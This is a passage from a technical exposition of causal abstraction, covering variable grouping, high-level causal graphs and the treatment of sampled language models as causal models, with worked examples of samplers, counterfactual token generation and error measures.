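$$Y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij} X_j + V_i,$$

where V_i is exogenous. The high-level model has only the two averages. Averaging the effects gives

$$\bar Y = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_{ij}\Big) X_j + \bar V.$$

The inner sum is the total of column j in the table of coefficients, and it says how much one more unit of X_j adds to all the effects together. If every column has the same total a, we can take it outside the sum, which leaves

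$$\bar Y = \frac{an}{m}\,\bar X + \bar V.$$

The average effect then depends on the causes only through their average.

Here is a small case with two causes, two effects and every V_i equal to zero. The average cause is 2 in each row of both versions.

| Causes (X_1, X_2) | Average effect if Y_1 = X_1 + 2X_2 and Y_2 = 2X_1 + X_2 | Average effect if Y_1 = X_1 + 2X_2 and Y_2 = 2X_1 + 3X_2 |
|---|---|---|
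| (4, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 6 | 8 |
| (0, 4) | 6 | 10 |

In the first version, both columns add up to 3, and the high-level rule is that the average effect is three times the average cause. In the second, the columns add up to 3 and 5, so the average cause does not determine the average effect. The weighted average (3X_1 + 5X_2)/8 would work as the high-level variable, because the average effect is always four times its value.

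Taken literally, Beckers and Halpern's definition rejects even the version with equal columns. It requires strong tau-abstraction, which tests every low-level intervention that has a translation. Setting X_1 to 5 and leaving X_2 alone still allows the average cause to be any number, so it translates to doing nothing, as preventing an earthquake did in the alarm example, even though it usually changes the average. Setting a dropped variable causes the same problem if that variable affects one that the high-level model keeps. Beckers and Halpern say that omega is undefined for partial settings in the averaging example, and they call the example constructive, so they presumably meant to test only whole groups. Geiger and colleagues and Lorenz and Tull include that restriction in the definition, and theirs is the better version to use.

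### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

Geiger and colleagues prove that every grouping of this kind can be decomposed into three elementary steps, in the order shown in the table. The conditions in the last column follow from the two-route test.

| Step | What the modeller does | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Drop variables | Replaces each dropped variable, wherever a rule uses it, with that variable's own causes | No allowed intervention sets a dropped variable. |
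| Merge variables | Turns a group into one variable whose value is the full list of the group's values | No allowed intervention sets only part of a group, and the groups don't influence each other in a circle. |
| Merge values | Treats several values of one variable as the same value | The merged values have the same effect on every other variable, as far as the high-level model can tell. |

Dropping a variable can be exact and still make the high-level model more complicated. Suppose we split the writer's text into two variables, one for whether the answer is correct and one for whether it shows working. The writer shows working only on easy questions, so the question determines the value of the working variable. If we drop that variable, the reviewer's rule must take the question as an input. The reviewer then accepts correct answers with probability 0.9 after an easy question and 0.7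 after a hard one. This model is right about every intervention on the answer or the verdict. But in this model the question directly influences the verdict, which it doesn't do in the low-level model. The model also can't predict what happens if someone adds working to the answer to a hard question.

Merging variables loses no information, because the merged variable keeps every value in the group. Merging values is the step that loses information. To state its condition exactly, let f be the rule for some variable, let y and y′ be two settings of all its endogenous causes, and let δ be the map that merges values. The step is exact if, for every rule f and every context u,

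$$\delta(y) = \delta(y') \quad \text{implies} \quad \delta\big(f(y,u)\big) = \delta\big(f(y',u)\big).$$

Geiger and colleagues mention the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. A model of the bird's pecking can safely merge crimson and scarlet into "red", since the bird pecks at both. But the reviewer treats w1 and w2 differently, so it isn't safe to merge them into "correct". When outputs are random, there is also the question of whether some average of the two could stand in for both.

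Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three steps with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x_1 and x_2. It has three internal variables:

$$Y_1 = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0), \quad Y_2 = \max(x_2 - x_1, 0), \quad Y_3 = x_1 + x_2.$$

The output is half the sum of Y_1, Y_2 and Y_3. The first step drops Y_3, so that the output's rule uses x_1 + x_2 directly. The second step merges Y_1 and Y_2 into a pair. The third step merges the pair's values into a single bit that indicates whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The high-level model uses this bit to choose which number to output.

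They present the result as a constructive abstraction, but the last step works only if we don't intervene on the pair. With inputs 1 and 2, the pair is (0, 1) and the output is 2. If we set the pair to (1, 0), the value it would have if the inputs were 2 and 1, the low-level output is still 2, since half of 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 is 2. In the high-level model, the bit now selects the first number, so the output is 1. The high-level model gives the right output for every input, but changing its internal variable doesn't have the same effect as changing the pair.

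### Concepts spread over many neurons

A partition assigns each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable. This is often too restrictive for neural networks, where many researchers think concepts are spread over overlapping sets of neurons. The remedy is to apply a reversible change of coordinates and then group the new variables.

Geiger and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs and an output that is 1 if both inputs are 1. Between them are two neurons that contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

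| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | −0.34 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 |

Both neurons respond to both inputs, so no grouping gives each input a neuron of its own. Rotating back produces two new variables,

$$H_1 = \cos 20^\circ\, N_1 - \sin 20^\circ\, N_2, \qquad H_2 = \sin 20^\circ\, N_1 + \cos 20^\circ\, N_2,$$

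which equal the first and second input exactly. Each can now form its own group.

Setting H_1 gives the neurons values that depend on H_2, so it is not an ordinary intervention, which would fix them at constant values. If both inputs are 1, setting H_1 to 0 moves the neurons from (1.28, 0.60) to (0.34, 0.94). If only the first input is 1, it moves them from (0.94, −0.34) to (0, 0). Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a broader class of interventions, which build a variable's new rule out of the old ones. They pick out families of these that behave like ordinary interventions in two ways: interventions on different variables can be applied in either order, and the later of two interventions on the same variable overrides the earlier one.

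The same method can divide a single low-level variable among several high-level ones. For example, a variable that holds 437 can be rewritten as three digits, and setting the middle digit to 9 changes the variable's value to 497.

Lorenz and Tull require that the change of coordinates not mix the model's inputs with its other variables, and that the new model have no causal cycles, including under the interventions of interest. If these conditions hold and a constructive abstraction follows the change of coordinates, the combined map passes the two-route test for every high-level intervention that sets variables to values.

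Geiger and colleagues prove that the change of coordinates is exact for any reversible map, so it provides no evidence about how the network works. All the evidence has to come from the grouping, and a researcher who can search through very complicated maps has more chances to find a grouping that fits. Researchers who claim to have found such a grouping should therefore state which maps they considered, such as rotations only.

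### Does strong abstraction imply grouping?

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that a strong tau-abstraction is constructive if it meets "a few minor technical conditions", which they didn't specify.

There is good reason to expect something like this, because strong abstraction is difficult to achieve when two high-level variables share low-level ones. It requires that ordinary low-level interventions alone can fix any high-level variable and leave the others completely free. The two lamps with a master switch meet this requirement but fail the two-route test. The pixel counts don't meet it, and neither does the rotated network, since fixing either neuron leaves both H_1 and H_2 free to vary.

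Lorenz and Tull discuss a more general form of the conjecture, in which strong abstraction allows any kind of low-level intervention. The rotated network therefore qualifies even though its neurons don't fall into groups. They observe that, in this setting, allowing only ordinary low-level interventions is equivalent to requiring a partition. This doesn't settle the original conjecture, because the definitions differ in other ways, and in February 2026 they still described that conjecture as unresolved. Someone who needs separate groups should therefore show them directly rather than infer them from strong abstraction.

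### Which arrows the high-level graph must keep

The grouping also largely determines the high-level causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) gives rules for drawing this graph, with a two-headed arrow between two variables that share a cause outside it.

- There is an arrow from one group to another if a variable in the first influences a variable in the second, either directly or through a chain of dropped variables.
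- There is a two-headed arrow between two groups if they share an outside cause, or if some dropped variable influences both. Here too, the influence can pass through other dropped variables.

By the first rule, dropping the writer's working produces an arrow from the question to the verdict.

In their own example, smoking and air pollution both lead to tar deposits in the lungs, which in turn lead to lung cancer and shortness of breath. Nobody can measure the tar, and a researcher wants to keep the other four variables separate. If every variable has to belong to a group, the tar must go with one of the four. Grouping it with smoking creates an arrow from pollution to the smoking group, so the two causes are no longer independent. Grouping it with cancer makes the cancer group a cause of shortness of breath.

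Dropping the tar avoids both problems. The graph then has an arrow from each cause to each illness, four in all, and a two-headed arrow between the illnesses. The two-headed arrow is needed because people with the same exposure to smoke and pollution can have different amounts of tar, and those with more are at higher risk of both illnesses. Without it, the illnesses would be unrelated in the model among people with equal exposure.

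Schooltink and Zennaro prove that if no values are merged, an abstraction that is correct for all interventions must have exactly this graph. They assume that every statistical independence in the model comes from its graph's structure, not from effects that happen to cancel out. They also prove the converse, that every graph drawn by these rules has a high-level model that matches the low-level one. If the abstraction merges values, some arrows may be unnecessary. For instance, if a question's difficulty affected only the length of the answer, a model that recorded only correctness wouldn't need an arrow from the question to the answer.

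### When two groups influence each other

The rules also require the high-level graph to have no cycles. Geiger and colleagues point out that merging variables often creates cycles, even if the low-level model has none.

An acyclic low-level model may have no acyclic high-level counterpart once its variables are grouped. Suppose a writer produces a draft, a reviewer accepts or rejects it, the writer produces a final version, and the reviewer gives a final verdict. The reviewer accepts correct texts and rejects wrong ones. The writer corrects a wrong draft after a rejection and changes nothing after an acceptance. Each step depends only on earlier ones, so this model is acyclic. Suppose also that the two texts form one high-level variable and the two verdicts form another. Setting both texts to "wrong" leads to two rejections, and setting both to "correct" leads to two acceptances, so the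 texts influence the verdicts. But if the draft is wrong, setting the verdicts to "reject, accept" leads to a correct final version, while "accept, accept" leads to a wrong one. The verdicts therefore also influence the texts, and no acyclic high-level model can match both effects.

Allowing circular dependencies is enough if the two high-level variables keep the full histories. Beckers and Halpern exclude such dependencies only for simplicity, and say their results still hold if the equations always have exactly one solution. That condition can easily fail in other models. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, X is 6 if Y is true and 0 otherwise, while Y is true if X is at most 5. These equations have no solution. If Y is instead true when X is above 5, there are two solutions, so the context no longer determines what happens.

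Allowing cycles doesn't help if the high-level model keeps only the final version and the final verdict. Setting the two verdicts to "reject, accept" or to "accept, accept" then translates to the same high-level intervention, "verdict ← accept", but the two settings lead to different final versions. It is better to group by round, with the draft and first verdict in one group and the final version and final verdict in the other, because influence then runs only from the first round to the second. But an intervention then has to set a round's text and verdict together, so the model can't predict how the reviewer would respond to a draft that somebody else supplied.

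## Abstracting a system with random outputs

A language model that samples its text can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Anyone who claims that a simpler model abstracts it must therefore say whether the two models have to agree on every run, given the same random numbers, or only on how often each result occurs. Agreement on frequencies depends only on the output probabilities, which can be estimated by running the model many times. Agreement on every run also depends on how the model turns random numbers into text, and two language models with identical output probabilities can do this differently.

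### Three ways to write down a sampled language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler picks one. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) treats the sampler as a function that takes these probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. The exogenous variables are the prompt and the random numbers, one for each output token. The output tokens are endogenous, and each depends on the prompt, the earlier output tokens and its own random number. This is a deterministic causal model, so all the definitions in the previous sections apply to it directly.

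Someone who doesn't know how the sampler works can use a kernel instead, such as the writer's table of output probabilities. The kernel contains everything one can learn from repeated runs, but it doesn't determine what the writer would have written on a particular occasion if the question had been different.

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) answers such questions without random numbers. A nondeterministic causal model has a causal graph and, for each variable, a distribution given its direct causes. In a counterfactual, a variable keeps its actual value if its direct causes would have had their actual values. Otherwise, it gets a fresh draw from its distribution.

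Suppose the writer gets an easy question wrong and the reviewer rejects the answer. Would the reviewer have accepted the answer if the question had been hard? Under Beckers's rule, the text is drawn again because the question has changed. With probability 0.6 it is w2, which the reviewer accepts with probability 0.7. With probability 0.4 it is w3 again, and the reviewer rejects it again because the text is the same. The probability of acceptance is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. In a new run on a hard question it would be 0.50, because the reviewer might accept w3.

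The deterministic model gives a third value for the probability of acceptance. Suppose that a hard question leads to w2 when the writer's seed is below 0.6 and to w3 otherwise. A writer who got the easy question wrong had a seed of at least 0.9, so the hard question also leads to w3. The reviewer then has the same text and the same seed, so this probability is 0.

Beckers proves that for a single language model, the rule reduces to running the model on a different prompt to find out what it might have written in response. This works because the whole prompt is among the direct causes of every output token, so changing the prompt means drawing every token afresh. The rule doesn't simplify this way for the writer and reviewer together, because the reviewer never sees the question.

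### Simulating a coin toss

Simmons proposes a definition of simulation based on the deterministic version. Under this definition, a language model simulates a system for an observer if the observer's causal model of that system is an abstraction of the language model.

The example is a fair coin. In the observer's model, the coin is in a "heads-causing" or a "tails-causing" state before the toss, each with probability one half, and that state determines how it lands. The observer can think of three prompts, "flip a coin", "toss a coin" and "simulate a coin", and uses each a third of the time. Tau maps the output "Heads" to heads and "Tails" to tails. The simulation succeeds if the distribution of outputs, mapped through tau, matches the distribution in the observer's model. Simmons considers several language models, each of which gives the same output probabilities for all three prompts.

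| Output probabilities | Sampler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Heads" 0.51, "Tails" 0.49 | Always picks the most likely token | Fails. Every toss is heads, so the total variation distance is 0.5. |
| "Heads" 0.51, "Tails" 0.49 | Draws from the two most likely tokens | Nearly succeeds, with a measured distance of about 0.01 |
| "Heads" 0.9, "Tails" 0.1 | Draws from the two most likely tokens | Fails, with a distance of 0.4 |
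| "H" 0.5, "T" 0.5 | Draws from the two most likely tokens | Fails, because tau doesn't cover these outputs. It succeeds if the observer adds them to tau. |
| "Heads" 0.5, "Tails" 0.5 | Draws from the two most likely tokens | Succeeds exactly |

The first two rows show that the sampler is part of the system, because the network is the same in both but only one of the two language models is a usable coin. The fourth row fails because of the observer's map, which can be repaired without changing the language model.

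However, the successful case is weak evidence of causal abstraction because the observer never intervenes. Simmons's model of the coin allows interventions in which somebody sets the coin's state, but the worked cases don't include any. They therefore test only for an exact transformation that allows just the empty intervention, and Beckers and Halpern showed that unrelated models can pass that test. A language model would also pass if it still gave heads and tails equally often after reading that somebody had placed the coin heads up.

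The criterion also averages over the prompts. Suppose a language model always answers "Heads" to "flip a coin", always answers "Tails" to "toss a coin", and is fair only when the prompt is "simulate a coin". Half of all its answers are heads, so it meets the criterion even though its answers to the first two prompts are fixed. We can avoid this by treating each prompt as an intervention, so that the distributions have to match for every prompt separately.

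### What the same seed would have produced

Some questions are about individual runs, such as how a language model's answer would have continued if one word had been different. In an example from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024), a model gives its favourite colour as blue and adds that it is the colour of the sea. If someone replaces "blue" with "purple" and lets the model continue, the sampler draws new random numbers, so the rest of the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the colour. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the state of the random number generator at every step and reuse the same noise after the change.

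Suppose the writer gets a hard question wrong. Whether it would have got an easy question right with the same seed depends on how the sampler uses that noise. All the samplers below produce the writer's usual probabilities.

| How the writer chooses its text | Probability that the easy answer would have been correct |
|---|---|
| Low seeds give correct answers to both kinds of question | 0.75 |
| Gumbel noise, reused | 0.78 |
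| Separate, independent seeds for easy and hard questions | 0.90 |
| Low seeds give correct answers to easy questions and wrong answers to hard ones | 1 |

In the first row, the writer gets hard questions wrong when its seed is 0.6 or higher. Three quarters of those seeds are below 0.9, so they give correct answers to easy questions. In the last row, seeds below 0.4 give wrong answers to hard questions, and all of those seeds give correct answers to easy ones. The output probabilities are consistent with any fraction from 0.75 to 1, and no number of ordinary runs can narrow that range.

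The second row describes the sampler that Chatzi and colleagues chose. It adds noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_{t'} \big(\log p_{t'} + G_{t'}\big).$$

Each G is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly its own probability. If we treat each of the writer's texts as one token, the same noise makes both answers wrong only when w3 scores higher than w2 on the hard question and higher than w1 on the easy one. This has probability 1/(1 + 0.6/0.4 + 0.9/0.1), or about 0.087. A hard question gets a wrong answer with probability 0.4, so when that happens, the chance that the easy answer would have been wrong as well is 0.087/0.4, or about 22%.

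Chatzi and colleagues chose this sampler for its counterfactual stability, which means that the output switches to a new token only if that token's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's. For example, if the model chose A when A had probability 0.6 and B had 0.4, it would still choose A at 0.7 and 0.3. They tested two open language models with 2,000 prompts and found that text regenerated with the same noise stayed closer to the original than text generated with new noise. Restricting the sampler to the most likely tokens, as many systems do, removes the guarantee of stability, but the same pattern held in practice.

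They also had the models invent census records and then changed each person's sex while reusing the noise. With one of the models, most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they were women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they were men. In the original records, the median income was the same for both sexes. The average change in income depends only on the output probabilities, so another sampler would give the same average in a large enough sample. But the share of people whose income stays the same depends on the sampler, and the Gumbel sampler favours repeating the original output.

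Beckers objects that stability is useful for some purposes and harmful for others. Suppose a language model picks one of 1,000 outputs with equal probability, whatever the prompt. After a change to the prompt, a fresh draw would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating the original output, but stability requires the output to stay the same every time. This hinders anyone looking for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different output. The Gumbel sampler also changes probabilities when stability does not require it. In another example, two outputs have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 under the new prompt. Stability would allow these probabilities to stay the same, but reusing the Gumbel noise changes them to 0.35 and 0.65.

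Modelling a computer's actual random number generator avoids such arbitrary choices, but Beckers argues that it answers the wrong question. If the generator takes its seed from the time of day, what the model would have written in response to a different prompt can depend on when the user sent it, and few people who ask about a different prompt care about the time. I would make an exception for developers who store seeds to replay failures, since for them the generator is part of the system.

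Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, raise a different objection to reusing noise. In their example, a language model playing a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual is a scene with a lion, where option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes the token "2" more likely, so a cautious choice in the bear scene makes a reckless one more likely in the lion scene. Their method adds a high-level variable for what the action means, here whether it is courageous. It works out what the observed meaning implies for the new scene, then draws an action with a suitable meaning. They prove that averaging the method's answers over the noise in the high-level variable gives back the model's ordinary output probabilities. In their tests, the meaning of the action stayed more consistent across scenes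 than under the token-level method.

### Matching by distribution and matching seed by seed

Beckers describes a case in which the output probabilities give no information about what an individual run would have produced under a different prompt. A simple version has two prompts, each of which produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the same seed, one sampler gives both prompts the same output, and another gives them opposite outputs. If a run produced 1, the other prompt would certainly have produced 1 with the first sampler and 0 with the second.

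The second sampler is a good test of the definitions. Let P be the prompt, Y the output and U a fair random bit. The low-level rule is

$$Y = U \oplus P,$$

where ⊕ ("exclusive or", or XOR) gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. P is 0 unless somebody sets it, and the allowed interventions are P ← 0 and P ← 1. The high-level model contains only Y, with the rule Y = U′ for another fair bit U′. Tau keeps Y and drops P, so both interventions translate to the empty one.

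| | U = 0 | U = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Y under P ← 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y under P ← 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y is 1 with probability one half in both rows and in the high-level model, so the high-level model is an exact transformation. It isn't a uniform transformation, because a map between contexts would have to send U = 0 to a high-level context in which Y is both 0 (from the first row) and 1 (from the second), which is impossible. For the same reason, it isn't a tau-abstraction, a strong tau-abstraction or a constructive abstraction.

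Real samplers can behave almost like this. Suppose a sampler sorts the tokens by probability and picks the most likely one whenever the seed is below that token's probability. One prompt gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49. Seeds below 0.51 then produce "Heads" for the first prompt and "Tails" for the second, and the other seeds produce the reverse, so changing the prompt reverses every toss. A sampler that always lists "Heads" first has the same output probabilities, but changing the prompt changes only 2% of its tosses.

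The XOR example also reveals an inconsistency in the preprint of *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. Beckers and colleagues extend the term "tau-abstraction" to probabilistic models but require only equal distributions, so the XOR pair qualifies. Their error measure for such models matches up the contexts and averages the distance between outcomes. Only two ways of matching the seeds preserve the probabilities. If U′ equals U, the models agree on every run under P ← 0 and disagree on every run under P ← 1. If U′ is the opposite of U, the reverse is true. With a distance of 1 between the two outputs, the error for the worst intervention is 1 either way. This contradicts the preprint's Proposition 4.5, according to which the error is zero exactly when the high-level model is a tau-abstraction. An error of zero does guarantee equal distributions, but the converse is false.

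Beckers and Halpern introduced uniform transformation so that a claim wouldn't depend on a convenient distribution over contexts. For a language model, this is a good reason to require a match for every mix of prompts, since users can change what they ask. It gives little reason to require a match for every distribution of seeds, because engineers design random number generators to produce the same uniform distribution every time. If we hold the seeds' distribution fixed and let the mix of prompts vary, the two models must have equal output distributions for each prompt. The XOR pair meets this requirement, unlike the coin that is fair only on average over its prompts.

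Matching seed by seed is right for claims about individual runs. Suppose a developer replays a failed run with the same seed and a different prompt to see whether the new prompt prevents the failure. In the XOR example, the output changes every time, but the high-level model predicts that it never will. Xia and Bareinboim show what this stricter match adds. When tau groups the low-level variables, a high-level model gives the right probabilities for all counterfactuals if and only if the two models are equivalent to a pair that forms a constructive abstraction. Here "equivalent" means having the same counterfactual probabilities, so relabelling the seeds makes no difference. For someone who never asks about individual runs, the stricter match has no benefit unless several components share a seed.

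| Definition | What has to match | Verdict for a sampled language model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Output distributions under each allowed intervention | Enough for claims about frequencies if each prompt counts as an intervention and there is a good reason for the choice of omega |
| Probabilistic version of tau-abstraction | The same, but tau determines omega | The best default for claims about frequencies |
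| Uniform transformation | The outcome for every prompt and seed | Too strict for claims about frequencies |
| Tau-abstraction | The same, but tau determines omega | Suitable for claims about individual runs, if the sampler is known |
| Strong tau-abstraction and constructive abstraction | The same, for a list of interventions that the modeller can't shorten | Suitable for individual runs when people may intervene in unforeseen ways |

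### Merging texts that lead to different verdicts

Merging w1 and w2 into "correct" fails even if only distributions have to match, because the reviewer accepts the two texts with different probabilities, 0.9 and 0.7. Changing the reviewer's sampler only affects the share of seeds on which the two texts get different verdicts, which can range from 20% to 40%.

Xia and Bareinboim call the requirement that this violates the abstract invariance condition. It extends the condition for merging the values of one variable to whole groups of variables. Let v and v′ be two low-level states, let u be a context, and let f_k give the values that the rules produce for group k. The condition is that, for every group k and every context u,

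$$\tau(v) = \tau(v') \quad \text{implies} \quad \tau_k\big(f_k(v,u)\big) = \tau_k\big(f_k(v',u)\big).$$

If two low-level states correspond to the same high-level state, their effects must also be the same at the high level. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model with the right counterfactual probabilities exists exactly when the low-level model, or one equivalent to it, meets this condition.

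The condition must hold for every seed, which is stricter than necessary for a claim about frequencies. If the groups have independent seeds, it is enough for v and v′ to lead to the same distribution over each group's high-level values. In the XOR example, dropping P is the same as merging its two values, which have opposite effects for every seed but lead to the same distribution, so it meets only the weaker condition. The reviewer fails the weaker condition too.

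One repair is to give C separate values for correct answers with working, correct answers without working, and wrong answers. In the example, this undoes the whole simplification because the writer has only three texts. But a real writer can produce an enormous number of texts, so sorting them into three kinds would still simplify the model a great deal. The claim would then be that the reviewer treats all texts of one kind alike, which can be tested by giving the reviewer several of each kind.

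Sometimes a different grouping works without adding any values. In Xia and Bareinboim's version of the cholesterol example, LDL and HDL are each high or low, and the probability of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 otherwise. The sum of LDL and HDL has three possible values, and the middle one merges the high-risk combination with low LDL and high HDL, where the risk is only 0.1. The difference, LDL minus HDL, also has three possible values, but it meets the invariance condition because it merges only "both high" with "both low", which carry the same risk.

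### Keeping the coarse variable

The other repair keeps C as it is and changes what an intervention on it means. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* develops this idea for "lossy" summaries, which discard information that has later effects. The paper, by the same researchers who proposed the invariance condition, points out that people can rarely check the condition in practice because they don't know the true low-level model, and that compressing data without regard to the condition is likely to violate it.

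Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and with probability 0.1 under plan 2. A data scientist merges plans 1 and 2 as "cheap". What is the effect of putting a customer on a cheap plan? The paper's answer is to choose between the two plans with the probabilities that the company itself would use. Of its cheap plans, the first company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, so its customers' claims succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company has the opposite preference, which gives 0.26. If each company has half the customers, as in the example's set-up, the overall probability is 0.5. (The paper's own figure of 0.596 comes from weighting the companies 70 to 30.)

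In general, the method splits a merged variable into the part that the high-level model keeps and a remainder that records which of the merged values occurred. The remainder becomes exogenous. For the writer, the intervention C ← c then stands for a random choice of text, with probabilities

$$P\big(w \mid \tau(w) = c,\; x\big),$$

where x is the question. An intervention that fixes C at the high level is therefore a soft intervention at the low level, because the text can still vary. With interventions defined in this way, the paper proves that its high-level model gives the right answer to every observational, interventional and counterfactual question that someone can ask in high-level terms. It calls such a model a projected abstraction.

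For the writer, C ← correct now means supplying the kind of correct answer the writer would have given to that question, with working if the question is easy and without if it is hard. The high-level model therefore needs an arrow from X to V, just as it did when we dropped the variable for working. We must also remove W ← w1 and W ← w2 from the allowed interventions, because supplying w1 in answer to a hard question gives an acceptance probability of 0.9, whereas the high-level model predicts 0.7.

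A single average acceptance rate can't replace the arrow from X to V. Of the correct answers the writer produces by itself, 60% follow easy questions, so the reviewer accepts 82% of them. If somebody makes every answer correct in the way just described, only half follow easy questions, and the reviewer accepts 80%. Without the arrow, the high-level model has one acceptance probability for correct answers, which can't be both 0.82 and 0.80. The rates differ because the question affects both whether the answer is correct and, through the working, the verdict.

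The paper gives three rules for adding arrows when X is a variable that merges values with different effects:

- If Z influences X and X influences Y, add an arrow from Z to Y.
- If Z and X share an outside cause and X influences Y, add a two-headed arrow between Z and Y and another between X and Y.
- If X influences both Z and Y, add a two-headed arrow between Z and Y.

The first rule produces the arrow from the question to the verdict. The third rule would apply if a second reviewer read the same text. Suppose the writer randomly showed or omitted its working, and both reviewers preferred answers that included it. Both reviewers would then accept the same answer more often than C and the question could explain, because either both would have seen the working or neither would have.

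After this repair, the high-level rule for V describes both the reviewer and the writer's habit of showing working only on easy questions. If an operator tells the writer to show its working every time, the reviewer will accept answers to hard questions with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The high-level model still predicts 0.50, so its rule for V is now wrong even though the reviewer hasn't changed. The finer C gives the correct probability, which makes it the better choice if people may change the writer. The coarse C with the extra arrow is adequate for only monitoring the system as it is.

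### Interventions that change a distribution

The operator's instruction to the writer is itself a soft intervention, and so is a change in temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T its probability is proportional to

$$p^{1/T}.$$

Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and near zero the model almost always picks the most likely one. If each of the writer's texts is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of a correct answer to a hard question from 0.6 to 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.69.

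Beckers points out that each setting effectively gives a different language model, but that a modeller can include the settings as variables. Changing the temperature is then an ordinary intervention on an added variable. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* offers a way to avoid adding this variable.

With kernels, translating a change to the writer is straightforward. If the writer's new kernel is f′, the new high-level kernel adds up the probabilities of the texts that tau merges:

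$$g'(c \mid x) = \sum_{w:\, \tau(w) = c} f'(w \mid x).$$

This always gives the right distribution for C, but it requires the new low-level probabilities. Applying the temperature formula directly to C can give a very different result. Suppose the writer has six ways of wording a correct answer, each with probability 0.1, and one wrong answer with probability 0.4. The correct answers have a total probability of 0.6, so applying the formula to C at temperature 0.5 gives 0.69 again. At the low level, each correct wording now has a weight of 0.01 and the wrong answer a weight of 0.16. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the probability of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.06/0.22, or about 0.27, because the most likely single text is wrong.

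The reviewer's rule can also change with temperature. In the running example, each kind of question has only one correct text, so the rule with an arrow from X to V holds at every temperature. Suppose instead that, for some question, the writer produces w1 with probability 0.4, w2 with 0.2 and w3 with 0.4. Two thirds of its correct answers show working, and the reviewer accepts correct answers with probability 0.83. At temperature 0.5, four fifths of them show working, and the probability of acceptance rises to 0.86. A high-level model with the coarse C therefore needs a new rule for V whenever the temperature changes, while a model with the finer C needs a new rule only for the writer.

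## Measuring the error when the match is not exact

The high-level model of the writer and reviewer gives every correct answer a 0.8 chance of acceptance, while the low-level reviewer accepts w1 with probability 0.9 and w2 with probability 0.7. Depending on the measure, the error of setting the answer to "correct" is 1, 0.1 or 0. The result depends on whether the measure compares individual outcomes or distributions, which distance it uses, and how it combines the distances for different interventions into one number.

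### Comparing outcomes or distributions

Beckers and colleagues start from a distance d between high-level states. For a context u and a low-level intervention i, each of the two routes ends at a high-level state, and the distance between these states is

$$D(u,i) = d\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\; M_H\big(\tau_U(u), \omega_\tau(i)\big)\Big).$$

For deterministic models, the error is the largest of these distances, using whichever surjective map between contexts makes it smallest:

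$$\min_{\tau_U}\; \max_{i,\,u}\; D(u,i).$$

The simplest choice of d is 0 for equal states and 1 for different ones. The error for the writer and reviewer is then 1, because some seeds lead to different verdicts on w1 and w2, and the high-level model is wrong about at least one of them. The error would still be 1 if the two acceptance probabilities were 0.801 and 0.799, because a maximum over contexts does not depend on how rare the bad contexts are.

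For probabilistic models, Beckers and colleagues therefore average over contexts:

$$\min_{\tau_U:\ \tau_U(P_L) = P_H}\; \max_{i}\; \sum_u P_L(u)\, D(u,i).$$

If the reviewer's seed is the same at both levels, the models disagree about w1 only for seeds between 0.8 and 0.9, and about w2 only for seeds between 0.7 and 0.8, so the error is now 0.1. The condition under the minimum requires τ_U to turn the low-level distribution over contexts into the high-level one, and sometimes no map can do this. For example, if the only low-level context variable is a fair coin and the only high-level one is a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, no map satisfies the condition and the error is undefined.

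The alternative is to compare the two distributions directly, which requires no map between contexts. For W ← w1, the total variation distance is also 0.1. With the 0-or-1 distance, the average over contexts cannot be smaller than the total variation distance, because if an event is 10 percentage points more likely in one model, the models must disagree in at least 10% of contexts. But the average can be much larger. In the XOR example, it was 1 even though the distributions were identical. As with exact matches, comparing the distributions is enough for claims about frequencies.

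### Choosing a distance

The table gives three distances between the low-level and high-level joint distributions of the answer and verdict. The last two columns use base-2 logarithms.

| Case | Acceptance, low level | Acceptance, high level | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W ← w1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.053 |
| W ← w2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.041 |
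| W ← w3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy question, no intervention | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.048 |
| Hard question, no intervention | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
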